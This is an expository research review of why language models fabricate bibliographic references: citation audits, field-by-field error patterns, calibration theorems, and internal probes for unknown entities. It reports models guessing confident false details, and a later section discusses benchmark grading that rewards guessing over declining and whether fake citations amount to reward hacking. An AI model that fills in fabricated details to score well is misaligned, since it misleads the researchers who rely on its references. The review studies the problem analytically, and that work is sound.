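Much larger studies support the general pattern. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and extracted 331,809. A program searched for each title and classified half of the references as fabricated. The fabrication rate ranged from 14.23% for a DeepSeek model to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan. Since the program checked only titles, it could count a reference with a wrong venue as valid.

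Xu and colleagues also sent the same requests repeatedly and calculated how often each model returned to the same titles:

stability = 1 − (number of different titles / total number of references)

A model that gives 120 references with only 50 different titles has a stability of 0.58. DeepSeek and Qwen-3 averaged about that for valid references, the highest of any model. No model averaged more than 0.23 for fabricated references. GPT-5 had 0.51 for valid references and 0.04 for fabricated ones, so it repeated many real papers but rarely fabricated the same reference twice. The most repeated titles included NeRF, a well-known paper in computer graphics, and U-Net, a standard method for analysing medical images.

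We would expect this if real references come from memory and fabricated ones are guesses that change with each draw. The ten-model audit *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found the same difference. Of the references that a model gave in at least two of three runs, 88.9% matched a real paper, compared with 28.6% of those it gave in only one. Models do not seem to copy their fabricated references from published ones either. Topaz and colleagues tested models on 50 passages that had been published with a known fabricated reference, and the models almost never repeated it.

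However, stability in the *GHOSTCITE* test doesn't measure only memory. The prompts contained example papers, and some of the most repeated titles are those of obscure recent papers that the models probably copied from these examples.

References with later publication years were much more likely to be fabricated. Xu and colleagues classified 27.61% of the references that the models dated to 2000 as fabricated, compared with 98.75% of those dated to 2025. This is partly because all 13 models came out between December 2024 and September 2025, so their training text contained few or no papers from 2025. Papers from the preceding years may have been in the training text, but other authors had not had much time to cite them.

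*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* tested this more directly by changing the request. The "seminal" version asked for the most important and influential papers on a topic, and the "recent" version asked for the most significant advances from 2020 to 2025. The models fabricated 55.0% of their references for the seminal version and 74.1% for the recent one. All ten models had a higher fabrication rate on recent work, by between 12 and 24 percentage points. Whether models obey a date limit is a separate question from whether the papers they list are real.

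Both rates are high partly because the audit used a strict check. Another model with web access searched for 75 of the references the check had rejected and found that 8 were real. New papers may also be harder to find in databases, which would somewhat exaggerate the difference between the rates. The prompts asked for at least eight papers and told the models to cite only papers they were confident exist, so a model that knew only three could not follow both instructions.

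In a 2025 study, Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers, and 15% of its records were completely right. In a 2026 study, Niimi asked GPT-5.2 without reasoning for famous papers, and 56% were completely right. Some of this improvement may come from the newer model, but some probably comes from the request, because famous papers are easier for a model to cite correctly than recent ones.

How well known a topic is also matters within a single field. Linardon and colleagues compared GPT-4o's references on major depressive disorder, a widely studied condition, with its references on two less familiar ones. GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. The sample was small, but the researchers checked every reference by hand and the result fits the larger studies.

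### A preference for highly cited papers

Models also choose famous papers more often than human authors do. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises experiments by Algaba and colleagues from the same year, in which models strongly favoured highly cited papers, shorter titles and prestigious venues. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, the median citation count of verified references was between 359 and about 1,130, depending on the model, compared with medians of 50 to 100 for the four fields it covered. Part of this difference arises because the audit could count citations only for real references, and models are more likely to get a famous paper right.

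Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, compared models with human authors citing in the same places, rather than with an entire field. They removed citations from 1,746 papers at leading conferences on language processing and had six models write replacements. The models cited popular papers more than the human authors had, which agrees with what Algaba and colleagues found. The models also cited older papers, whereas Algaba and colleagues had found a preference for recent ones. The studies used different tasks, and authors in language processing cite a lot of very new work, which may explain the disagreement.

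In computer science, this preference makes a request for journal articles harder to satisfy. Niimi's published examples of almost perfect recall are the papers on GPT-3, Swin Transformer, Vision Transformer, diffusion models and tabular data, all of which appeared at conferences. Three of the four papers in Niimi's examples of serious errors appeared in journals or magazines. Nine selected examples cannot establish a rate, but a plausible reason for the difference is that leading artificial intelligence conferences usually put their papers online for free, while many journals charge for access.

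*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* offers some support for this explanation. Between 77% and 92% of the verified references were free to read, compared with roughly 50 to 55% of published research. Models also fabricated more references in structural engineering, where researchers publish mainly in subscription journals, than in any of the other three fields. A request for only journal articles may therefore leave articles whose details a model is less able to reproduce correctly.

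## Where do wrong venues, volumes, pages and years come from?

When a model can reproduce a paper's title but not where it appeared, it usually gives a venue that is common for such papers, and a volume and page range that fit that venue. The wrong details are therefore often consistent with each other, which makes the error hard to notice.

### Filling in one field at a time

The token probabilities of a record can also be grouped by field. Niimi's prompts listed the fields in the order author, year, title, journal, volume, number and pages, so the probability of a whole record is:

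P(record | prompt) = P(author | prompt) × P(year | prompt, author) × P(title | prompt, author, year) × P(venue | prompt, author, year, title) × P(volume | …, venue) × P(number | …, volume) × P(pages | …, number)

The dots stand for the prompt and all the earlier fields, so an error in one field changes the probabilities of the fields after it.

Suppose the model has written the authors, year and title and has reached the venue. If it has memorised the record, nearly all the probability goes to the true venue. If it has not, the probability spreads over the venues where such a paper might appear. For a model that had learned the statistics of its training text perfectly, Bayes' rule would give the shares:

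P(venue | title) ∝ P(venue) × P(title | venue)

The probability that a model outputs a venue depends on how common the venue is in the training text and how typical the title is of that venue. Suppose a large conference has 20 times as many records in the training text as a small journal, but the title is five times as typical of the journal. The conference is still four times as probable, so at a temperature of 1 the model outputs it in four cases out of five. The model therefore defaults to a common venue unless it has memorized the paper or the title is much more typical of another venue.

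### The Switch Transformers record

The misplaced Switch Transformers paper from Niimi's 2025 study shows how such errors fit together. GPT-4.1 got only the title right:

| Field | GPT-4.1's record | Correct record |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Shazeer, He, Strope, Roy and Wu | Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer |
| Year | 2023 | 2022 |
| Venue | NeurIPS | *Journal of Machine Learning Research* |
| Volume and number | 36 | 23(120) |
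| Pages | 8580–8594 | 1–39 |

The volume number matches the venue and year that the model had just written, although it is wrong for this paper. The NeurIPS proceedings have one volume a year, and in correct records from the same study, volume 33 is from 2020 and volume 34 is from 2021. The volume number is therefore the year minus 1987, which gives 36 for 2023.

A model can learn which NeurIPS volume goes with which year without remembering any particular paper, because every NeurIPS record from the same year repeats the pairing. Once GPT-4.1 had written "2023" and "NeurIPS", 36 was by far the most likely volume. The page range doesn't follow from the venue and year, so the model could only produce a likely one.

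Other research has found that early errors lead to later ones. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), models that answered a question wrongly often defended their answer with false statements, which they recognised as false when asked about them separately. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) measured how much more likely a claim was to be unsupported when the previous claim was unsupported. The ratio rose with model size from 1.28 to 2.85, or from 1.08 to 1.71 when counting only answers with both supported and unsupported claims.

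Both studies concern statements in running text. A researcher could test for the same effect in references by giving the model the correct year and venue and checking whether the volume and pages improve. Niimi did not run this test, so GPT-4.1 may have stored more information about the Switch Transformers paper than its record suggests.

### Do the year and volume match in other wrong records?

We can check several more of the errors Niimi reported the same way, using correct records from the same journals. The table includes examples from Niimi's journal-only study.

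| Paper in the model's record | Volume and year written | Correct volume and year | Do the written volume and year match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative adversarial networks | *Communications of the ACM* 66, 2023 | Same journal, 63, 2020 | Yes |
| Benchmarking graph neural networks | *Journal of Machine Learning Research* 22, 2021 | Same journal, 24, 2023 | Yes |
| A non-existent review of knowledge distillation | *IEEE Access* 8, 2020 | None | Yes |
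| A non-existent paper on customer data | *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice* 12(1), 2010 | None | Yes, if the journal has four issues per volume |
| Autoformer | *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering* 35, 2021 | NeurIPS 34, 2021 | No, volume 35 is from 2023 |

In each of the first two rows, the journal is right, but the year and volume are wrong by the same amount. The *Communications of the ACM* record is three years too late and three volumes too high. The graph neural networks record is two years too early and two volumes too low.

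The exception, Autoformer, may not be a real one. The correct record of a survey in Niimi's 2025 study also pairs volume 35 of that journal with 2021, presumably because the survey appeared online before it was printed. The model may have learned the mismatch from records like this.

Three more errors pair 2023 with volume 11 of the *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, 2023 with volume 163 of *Neural Networks*, and 2022 with volume 162 of a machine learning conference. These pairings look plausible, but Niimi's studies contain no correct records from the same venues to compare them with. Niimi also selected these examples for publication and did not count how often the year and volume matched across all the wrong records, so we cannot estimate a rate from them.

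*What has ChatGPT read?* (2023), a study of archaeological references, describes the same pattern in early versions of ChatGPT. One reference had the year 2012 instead of 2013 and volume 36 instead of 37, and the journal did publish volume 36 in 2012. But another reference cited volume 7 of a journal that had stopped at volume 5.

*ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers* (2023) put 160 questions to ChatGPT and received 450 references, of which 385 did not exist. Many of these false references gave a real journal, with a volume and issue that matched the stated year. A reader who checks only whether the journal published that volume in that year would therefore accept many of them.

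### Page numbers and plausible digits

Page ranges are harder to get right because the journal and year do not determine them. Niimi's published examples contain eight wrong or invented page ranges, all between 10 and 19 pages long. The five correct NeurIPS records in the two studies run from 12 to 25 pages. The model seems to have learned how long papers usually are, and it generated an end page to fit the start page. The Switch Transformers paper is 39 pages long, but GPT-4.1's record gives it 15.

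An invented page range may also start at a page where no paper begins. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a check of references in computing education research, found a published reference to page 974 of a 2023 conference's proceedings, where no paper starts. The page number is plausible for a large conference, and only someone who looks at the proceedings would notice the error.

Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, investigated how models choose digits when they are wrong. Benford's law describes the first digits of numbers in many natural collections of data:

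P(first digit is d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

In many real-world datasets, about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Shao and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 22.4-terabyte collection of pretraining data. They then gave six open models arithmetic problems whose correct answers used all ten digits equally often. The models wrote small digits too often, and the bias was even stronger in the first wrong digit of Mistral-7B's answers. They traced the bias mainly to the later layers of the network.

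Small digits might be more common in wrong page numbers for the same reason, but nobody appears to have tested this on references. The start pages in Niimi's eight examples begin with 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 8, 8 and 9, but eight examples are too few to show a pattern. Volume numbers would be a poor test because the year and journal largely determine them.

### Common venues and names as defaults

Fabricated papers show a model's defaults most clearly because there is no true record to recall. With reasoning on, the two models in Niimi's journal-only study fabricated 57 papers, of which 19 (33%) were attributed to IEEE journals and 25 (44%) were surveys. Niimi points out that a journal such as *IEEE Access* suits almost any topic because it publishes many papers on many subjects, and that adding "a survey" to a topic makes a believable title. The journal-only request certainly affected these choices,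 so a model might have different defaults without it.

Zhao and colleagues tested several kinds of instructions and found the same pattern in software engineering. Models paired well-known venues, such as *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*, with titles that had never appeared there. The models also combined surnames common in the field into author lists that matched no paper.

When a model has information about a paper, a wrong venue is often close to the right one. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for complete records. The models confused *JCO Oncology Practice* with the *Journal of Clinical Oncology*, and *Physical Review A* with *Physical Review Letters*. They also listed published conference papers as preprints. These models could search the web,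 so some errors may come from the pages they found rather than from memory.

Language models also default to familiar author names. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in research papers and preprints to estimate how many were non-existent since language models came into wide use. Names in the non-existent references were 22.2% less likely to belong to an existing researcher than names in real ones. When they did, that researcher had on average 68.8% more publications than researchers named in comparable real references. A prominent researcher's name occurs more often in the training text, so a model is likely to generate it for a paper it has not memorized.

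Fabricated author lists also tend to be shorter. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, references that the audit could not verify averaged 1.81 authors, compared with 2.07 for verified ones, and only 5% used "et al.", compared with 22%. Models have default dates as well. In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a model asked for the exact publication dates of 50 works usually gave the right year but 1 January as the day.

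### When similar records merge

Some errors combine parts of several real records. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" at NeurIPS in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in *Communications of the ACM* in 2020. GPT-4.1 listed their names and the 2020 paper's journal, but gave the title as "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". The first part comes from the 2014 paper's title, and the rest resembles a survey's. The 2020 paper had 19,612 citations, so its details probably appeared many times in the model's training data.

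The non-existent paper on customer data seems to be a similar mixture. Niimi found two of its author names in one real paper, the start of its title in another and its journal in a third source. *What has ChatGPT read?* also describes references made from real authors' names and fragments of real titles.

Niimi compares this merging to a Hopfield network, a mathematical model of memory that stores patterns and completes a partial one by moving towards the nearest stored pattern. If two patterns are very similar, the network can settle on a mixture of them. In a modern version, the result is a weighted average of the stored patterns, with weights

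weight of pattern i = exp(β × sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β × sⱼ)

where sᵢ is the pattern's similarity to the input and β controls how strongly the network prefers the closest match. With β = 10 and two patterns at similarities of 0.95 and 0.94, the weights are about 52% and 48%, so the result is almost an even mixture. Ramsauer and colleagues showed in 2021 that attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens, performs the same kind of calculation.

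Niimi describes the comparison as a conceptual analogy, not a proven mechanism. One weakness is that attention combines information from the text the model is processing, but the two Goodfellow papers were not in the prompt. The model had to retrieve them from its weights, and the result about attention does not show that the weights store whole records as separate patterns.

The field-by-field formula can explain the same error more simply. After the model writes the names of Goodfellow and his co-authors, titles and journals from both papers are likely continuations, and nothing forces it to take them from the same paper. To support the Hopfield explanation specifically, an experiment would need to show mixtures that the formula does not predict.

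### Which fields improve with fame?

Niimi examined the 68 partly wrong records from the 2025 study to see which fields GPT-4.1 learned first. The number of correct fields, out of seven, tended to rise with the paper's citation count. The rank correlation, which compares the order of the records on the two measures, was 0.667.

The accuracy of titles and first authors began to improve at relatively low citation counts. The other authors and the venue were almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations and improved above that. Volumes and pages improved only slightly and remained unreliable even for highly cited papers. Niimi attributes this order to how often each field appears outside reference lists.

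The year had almost no correlation with citations (0.038). Niimi suggests that GPT-4.1 has memorised the year along with the title for only a few landmark papers, and otherwise generates a year when research on the topic was most active.

But the prompt is another possible explanation. It was a request for "recent" papers, and its example record was dated 2023. In all four detailed examples of errors that Niimi published from this study, GPT-4.1 dated the paper to 2023, although the papers had appeared in 2020, 2020, 2021 and 2022. The model also had to write the year before the title, so it could not use the title to recall the year.

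The word "recent" was probably a stronger influence than the example record. The example also contained volume 12, number 3 and pages 123 to 145, and none of the four errors repeats those values. Niimi's journal-only prompt also used 2023 in its example record but asked for "famous" papers, and none of the four detailed examples from that study has the year 2023. The model gave 2021 for the graph neural networks paper, which appeared in 2023. This comparison is weak evidence because the two studies used different models. A direct test would use one model and change only the word "recent" or the example year.

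The selection of records may also have hidden a relationship between the accuracy of the year and citations. Niimi left the 15 completely correct records out of the field results. So if GPT-4.1 gets the title, authors and venue of a famous paper right, the record is included only if something else is wrong, such as the year.

With only 68 records, the 95% confidence interval for the year's correlation is wide, from about −0.20 to 0.27. It includes the volume's correlation of 0.252, so the data do not clearly show that the year behaves differently from the volume. The two fields are also linked, because a model that writes the wrong year and then the volume matching that year gets both wrong, even if it names the right journal.

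### A larger test of individual fields

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) measured field accuracy on a much larger scale in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. They asked nine open models for lists of 5, 10 and 15 references on 50 computer science topics, in eight citation styles, and collected about 108,000 references. They checked each field against OpenAlex, a database of research publications, and used another model with web search to resolve unclear cases. Two experts who reviewed 200 of the resulting labels agreed with 93% of them.

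The table compares the correlations from Niimi's study with the average accuracy of the nine models in Chen and colleagues' lists of 15 references.

| Field | Niimi: correlation with log of citations | Chen and colleagues: average accuracy (lowest to highest model) |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 0.602 | 30.1% (10.9–40.2%) |
| First author | 0.504 | Not graded separately |
| Other authors | 0.567 | Not graded separately |
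| All authors | Not graded together | 9.0% (3.4–13.3%) |
| Venue | 0.373 | 24.4% (12.5–38.6%) |
| Pages | 0.305 | Not tested |
| Volume | 0.252 | Not tested |
| Year | 0.038 | 31.2% (21.5–40.6%) |
| DOI (a permanent identifier) | Not tested | 23.6% (6.4–53.5%) |

On average, titles and years were more accurate than venues, and author lists were the least accurate. Chen and colleagues write that this order held for every model and list length, but in their figures one DeepSeek model named the venue correctly slightly more often than the title in lists of 10 and 15. Citation style made almost no difference, so asking for a different one is unlikely to improve accuracy. The first two references in a list were more accurate than the later ones.

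Authors are among the first details learned in one study and the least accurate in the other. Most of this apparent disagreement comes from the grading. Niimi graded the first author separately, and accepted a shortened list of the other authors if the names given were right. Chen and colleagues gave the whole list one grade, so a record with the right first author could still fail because of a co-author.

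Rao and Callison-Burch graded the same records in two ways. Accuracy was 90.7% when only the first author's surname had to be right and 79.6% when all the surnames did. About a third of the records that failed the stricter test had shortened author lists, and 27% failed only because names were written differently. Strict grading therefore makes models look somewhat worse at recalling authors than they are.

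The findings about years disagree because Niimi measured whether accuracy rises with fame, while Chen and colleagues measured how often the answer is right. A model can often guess the right year because most papers on a current topic come from a short period, and this works about as well for little-known papers as for famous ones. Accuracy would then be moderate and have little relationship to citation counts. In Chen and colleagues' format, the year also came after the title and venue, so the model could use both to choose it.

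A model does not get each field right or wrong independently. For Qwen2.5-32B, the model with the highest total accuracy, the accuracies in lists of 15 were 13.1% for authors, 40.2% for titles, 40.6% for years, 38.6% for venues and 53.5% for DOIs. If these were independent, only about 0.4% of its records would have all five right:

0.131 × 0.402 × 0.406 × 0.386 × 0.535 ≈ 0.004

The actual total was 8.0%, about 18 times as high. Correct details cluster in a small group of records, as we would expect if the model remembers some papers well and guesses at the rest. Some of this clustering occurs because every field of a non-existent paper counts as wrong.

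### Can the model's internal state reveal a wrong field?

Chen and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5-32B's internal calculations differ between correct and wrong fields. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. They fed the generated references back into the model and recorded the hidden states for each field. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the field was wrong. References on the same topic never appeared in both the training and test sets.

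The researchers measured each probe by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong field a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. Probes had AUCs between 0.81 and 0.92 on the field they were trained on. On a different field, such as when the researchers used the author probe on venues, the AUCs fell to between 0.46 and 0.59, close to guessing.

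Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents errors differently for each field, so the numerical pattern that helps a probe find a wrong author does not help it find a wrong venue. The total accuracy still shows that fields are often right or wrong together. The separation between error patterns was weaker in a second model, Mistral-Small-24B, where probes worked noticeably better across fields.

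The probes may rely partly on the words and digits themselves rather than on a sign that the model is unsure. The year probe worked best at layer 2 of 64, where the model has done very little processing. It could have learned that some years are wrong more often than others. Xu and colleagues found higher fabrication rates for later years, so the digits alone help predict whether a year is wrong. A probe that had learned to flag "2025" would not work on author names.

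The probes also read a field's hidden states after the model had written it, so they can help detect an error but do not show that the model had information about the error beforehand. The researchers also switched off selected neurons to reduce errors, and a later section on possible remedies discusses this.

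## Why does the model guess instead of leaving a field empty?

A model guesses a page number partly because its pretraining text contains many page numbers and very few empty fields. Later training can teach it to leave a field empty, but the tests that developers use to compare models usually give no credit for this. Niimi found in 2025 that telling the model in the prompt that it may leave a field empty doesn't solve the problem.

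### GPT-4.1 was free to leave fields empty

In the 2025 study, Niimi instructed GPT-4.1 to leave any field it was unsure about empty, but 85 of its 100 records still contained an error.

Niimi published six of the wrong records in detail. In five of them, GPT-4.1 filled in both the volume and the pages, and got both wrong. In the sixth, it left out the volume, number and pages but gave the title of a paper that does not exist, "Self-Attention for Raw Numerical Tabular Data", so an empty field doesn't mean the rest of a record is reliable. Niimi does not report how many fields GPT-4.1 left empty, so the option to leave them empty may have prevented some errors.

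In the first version of the study, Niimi wrote that the required format, which allowed no explanations, effectively ruled out answers such as "I don't know". This is true of whole records, because the prompt asked for five papers per topic and offered no way to return fewer, but it is not true of single fields. The journal-only prompt of 2026 instead required every field, but also asked for a score from 0 to 100 for the model's confidence that each paper existed as described. A model could therefore express doubt about a paper, but not about its page numbers alone.

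Models also guess when asked simpler questions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

Writing one token at a time also makes the model less likely to leave a field empty. Suppose the model has reached the page-range field for a paper it does not remember. It gives a probability of 10% to closing the quotation marks at once, which would leave the field empty, and 90% to starting with a digit, including 30% for the digit 1. Thousands of page ranges share that 90%, so the empty field is more probable than any one of them. But the software picks only the next token, and once that token is a digit, the field can no longer be empty. The software picks 1 if it always takes the most probable token,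 and it picks a digit nine times out of ten if it draws at random according to these probabilities.

### Facts that appear only once in training

There is also a mathematical reason to expect a model that has only been pretrained to guess. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that well-calibrated models must produce hallucinations, or plausible but false statements, at some minimum rate.

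A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala extend this idea to models that generate text. They group statements by how likely the model is to generate them. The model is calibrated if the statements in each group are, on average, as common in real text as in its output. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration because it rewards accurate probabilities.

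Their result concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. They use the example of who ate what for lunch, when, where and why. For simplicity, they assume that the training text contains no errors and that each document states at most one such fact. They also assume that, after training, all the statements the model has not seen are equally likely to be true. Then, with a probability of at least 99%:

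hallucination rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible false statements) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and the "share seen once" is the number of facts that appear in exactly one document, divided by n. Miscalibration is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model.

Suppose a model trains on one million posts about lunches, and 200,000 of these lunches appear in only one post. Suppose also that there are 100,000 plausible false statements for every true one. For a perfectly calibrated model, the minimum is:

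0.20 − 0 − 300/100,000 − 7/√1,000,000 = 0.20 − 0.003 − 0.007 = 0.19

At least 19% of the lunches that the model describes will be false. The reasoning rests on I. J. Good's 1953 finding, which built on an idea of Alan Turing's, that the share of observations that have occurred only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. About 20% of future posts will therefore describe lunches that are missing from the training text. A calibrated model must assign about that much probability to unseen lunches, but it cannot distinguish the few true ones from the many false ones.

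If the model's miscalibration were 0.15, the minimum would fall to 4%. A less calibrated model can therefore make fewer errors, but it won't necessarily do so. Kalai and Vempala suggest that training after pretraining can reduce hallucinations in this way. They cite GPT-4, whose probabilities on a multiple-choice exam were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

### Why this does not explain most fabricated references

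Kalai and Vempala do not think their result covers references to publications. They write that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about facts that tend to appear more than once, such as references. Even a paper that nobody cites often appears in its authors' CVs, on their institutions' websites and in several publication indexes. The main exception they mention is very recent work, such as a paper published within the last day.

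If papers mentioned only once made up 2% of all mentions of papers in the lunch example, instead of 20%, the minimum would be 1%. GPT-4.1 invented 17% of the papers in Niimi's 2025 study, which is consistent with a minimum of 1%, but that minimum leaves most of the rate unexplained. The result also describes text that a model generates without a prompt. Kalai and Vempala expect more errors when a prompt differs from the training text, as a request for five recent papers on a narrow topic might.

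They suggest limited capacity as another cause. A model may have far more weights than there are papers, but it must also use them to store many other kinds of information. Data from Chen and colleagues support this. In lists of 15 references, Qwen2.5-14B gave the correct DOI 20.0% of the time, and the larger Qwen2.5-32B 53.5%. A DOI is hard to guess, so most of this gain probably comes from better memory. The share of records with all five fields correct rose from 2.9% to 8.0%.

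Some fields are also much rarer than titles. A paper's title might appear 40 times in the training text and its page range only once. Kalai and Vempala consider whole references, but their argument can also apply to single arbitrary fields, such as page ranges. This difference in frequency could explain why GPT-4.1 often got the title right and the pages wrong.

Rarity explains the Switch Transformers record less well, because that paper is highly cited and its journal, volume and pages presumably appeared in the training text more than once. GPT-4.1 either did not store these details or could not retrieve them.

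Obscure papers may fit the original argument better. Kalai and Vempala note that in many large collections, the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows. If this is true of papers, some will always be rare, even though CVs and indexes also list papers. Neither they nor Niimi counted how often references occur in a training set, so the share that appears only once is unknown.

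### Why writing a correct answer is harder than recognising one

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument in 2025 to cover prompts, answers such as "I don't know", and errors of any kind. They compare generating a valid answer with judging whether a plausible answer is valid, and prove that a model that would do badly at judging must also make errors when generating.

The second task is a test in which half the answers are valid ones from the training text and half are errors chosen at random. The model's own probabilities serve as the test-taker. An answer counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and as an "error" otherwise. The theorem is:

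err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − δ

In this formula, err is the share of generated answers that are wrong, and err_iiv ("is it valid?") is the share of test answers that the model's probabilities classify wrongly. For a prompt c, V_c is the set of valid answers and E_c is the set of plausible errors. The formula uses the sizes of the largest V_c and the smallest E_c across all prompts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at the threshold.

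The proof is short when there is only one prompt, with V valid answers and E errors. The threshold is then 1/E.

1. Suppose the test labels a share a of the errors as valid. Each of these has a probability above 1/E, so the model generates them with a total probability of at least a.
2. Suppose the test labels as errors a group of valid answers that make up a share b of the training text. A calibrated model must then also give a probability of about b to answers below the threshold, with a difference of at most δ.
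3. The valid answers below the threshold can account for at most V/E of that probability. The rest, at least b − V/E − δ, goes to errors.
4. The total error rate is therefore at least a + b − V/E − δ. Half the test consists of errors and half of valid answers, so err_iiv is (a + b)/2, which gives the theorem.

A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. If the test misclassifies 10% of the answers and δ is 0, the model must give a wrong date at least 0.20 − 2/364, or about 19%, of the time.

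The minimum error rate in the theorem depends partly on how many plausible wrong answers a field has. Suppose there are 20 plausible wrong venues for a paper. The true venue and an empty field are both valid answers, so we subtract 2/20, or ten percentage points. A page range could have 100,000 plausible wrong answers, so we subtract almost nothing. The minimum error rate is therefore higher for pages than for venues, if the test is equally difficult for both.

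The theorem is also limited when the answer is a list, because Kalai and colleagues count an open-ended answer as an error if it contains at least one falsehood. A list of ten papers with one wrong page number would count the same as a list of ten invented papers. They acknowledge that counting the errors in an answer would be more natural.

They also prove that, for arbitrary facts, a calibrated model's error rate need not be much higher than the share of facts seen only once in training. If fabricated references are much more common than that, the cause must lie in the model or its later training. One cause they list is a poor model, which either cannot represent the facts well or has not learned them well. This is consistent with the suggestion of limited capacity.

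### How grading rewards a guess

These results apply to models straight after pretraining. A developer could then train a model to say "I don't know" whenever it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score is p for guessing and 0 for "I don't know", so even a page range with a 1% chance of being right is worth writing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used this kind of grading. The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit for admitting uncertainty, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

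They propose stating a confidence level t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for a guess is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

A guess has an expected score above zero only if p, its chance of being right, is greater than the confidence level t. When t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A guess with a 50% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.5 − 4.5 = −4, so the model should leave the answer out.

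This argument shows which behaviour scores best, but not how much the scores influence a model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that current tests set the wrong incentives but do not directly cause hallucinations. The tests affect a model only if developers train it with similar grading or choose between versions by their scores. None of the ten benchmarks involves writing a reading list, so the incentive could affect how a model fills in page numbers only if a habit of answering hard questions carried over to references.

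Kalai and Vempala (2024) presented later training as a way to reduce hallucinations that also makes the model less well calibrated. In his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) argued that later training makes hallucinations worse because it penalises "I don't know" as much as an error. Both can be true, since the effect depends on what developers reward.

### Objections and replies

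*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the idea that rewards cause hallucinations. It argues mainly that this type of model always has to produce a next token and has no mechanism for withholding an answer, so rewards can change the style of what it writes but can't stop it from writing something.

A model can decline to answer by writing "I don't know" or an empty string. Both are sequences of tokens like any other, so training can make either more probable. Kalai and colleagues pointed out that a model that always says "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Real models also decline sometimes, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in the biomedical test.

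Another objection is that hallucinations are inevitable. Niimi cites an argument by Banerjee and colleagues that no algorithm can reliably determine whether a model will answer correctly, which also limits a model's ability to check itself. Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are inevitable only for models with no training beyond pretraining. As a counterexample, they describe a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

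That system is far less useful than a language model, but it shows something Niimi's argument leaves out. A model that has forgotten a page range cannot check whether a guess is right, but to leave the field empty it only needs some sign that it does not remember.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) criticizes Kalai and colleagues more narrowly, for naming two causes without separating them in an experiment: a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its reward for not declining to answer. The 2026 study is designed to compare questions about obscure but real papers with questions that have no answer. An honest reply would differ between the two cases, but the model is about equally unable to supply the fact in both, so a difference in its answers would be hard to explain by missing knowledge alone.

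### Signals for known and unknown names

A model can leave a field empty at the right time only if its internal calculations contain a signal that distinguishes what it remembers from what it does not. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a signal for names in two sizes of Google's open Gemma 2 model, and they repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They left out the names in between. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's hidden states into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. They calculated how much more often each direction was active on one group of names than on the other.

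Some directions were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. One direction responded to the unknown song "Turquoise Submarine" and another to the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine". The same two directions separated known names from unknown ones for all four types of name, and the directions that did this most clearly were in the middle layers. The unknown-name directions were also more active on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

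To find out whether these directions affect the answer, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the model's hidden state as it read the question:

new state = old state + α × direction

The number α sets the strength of the change. The researchers asked the smaller Gemma chat model 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction made it decline to answer almost every time, while adding the known-name direction made it decline slightly less often than usual. Removing the unknown-name direction from the weights made it decline much less often. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

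The researchers had found these directions with autoencoders trained on the base model, the version before instruction tuning. The signal therefore comes from pretraining, and later training seems to connect it to replies such as "I don't have access to that information". This weakens the claim that models have no way to withhold an answer.

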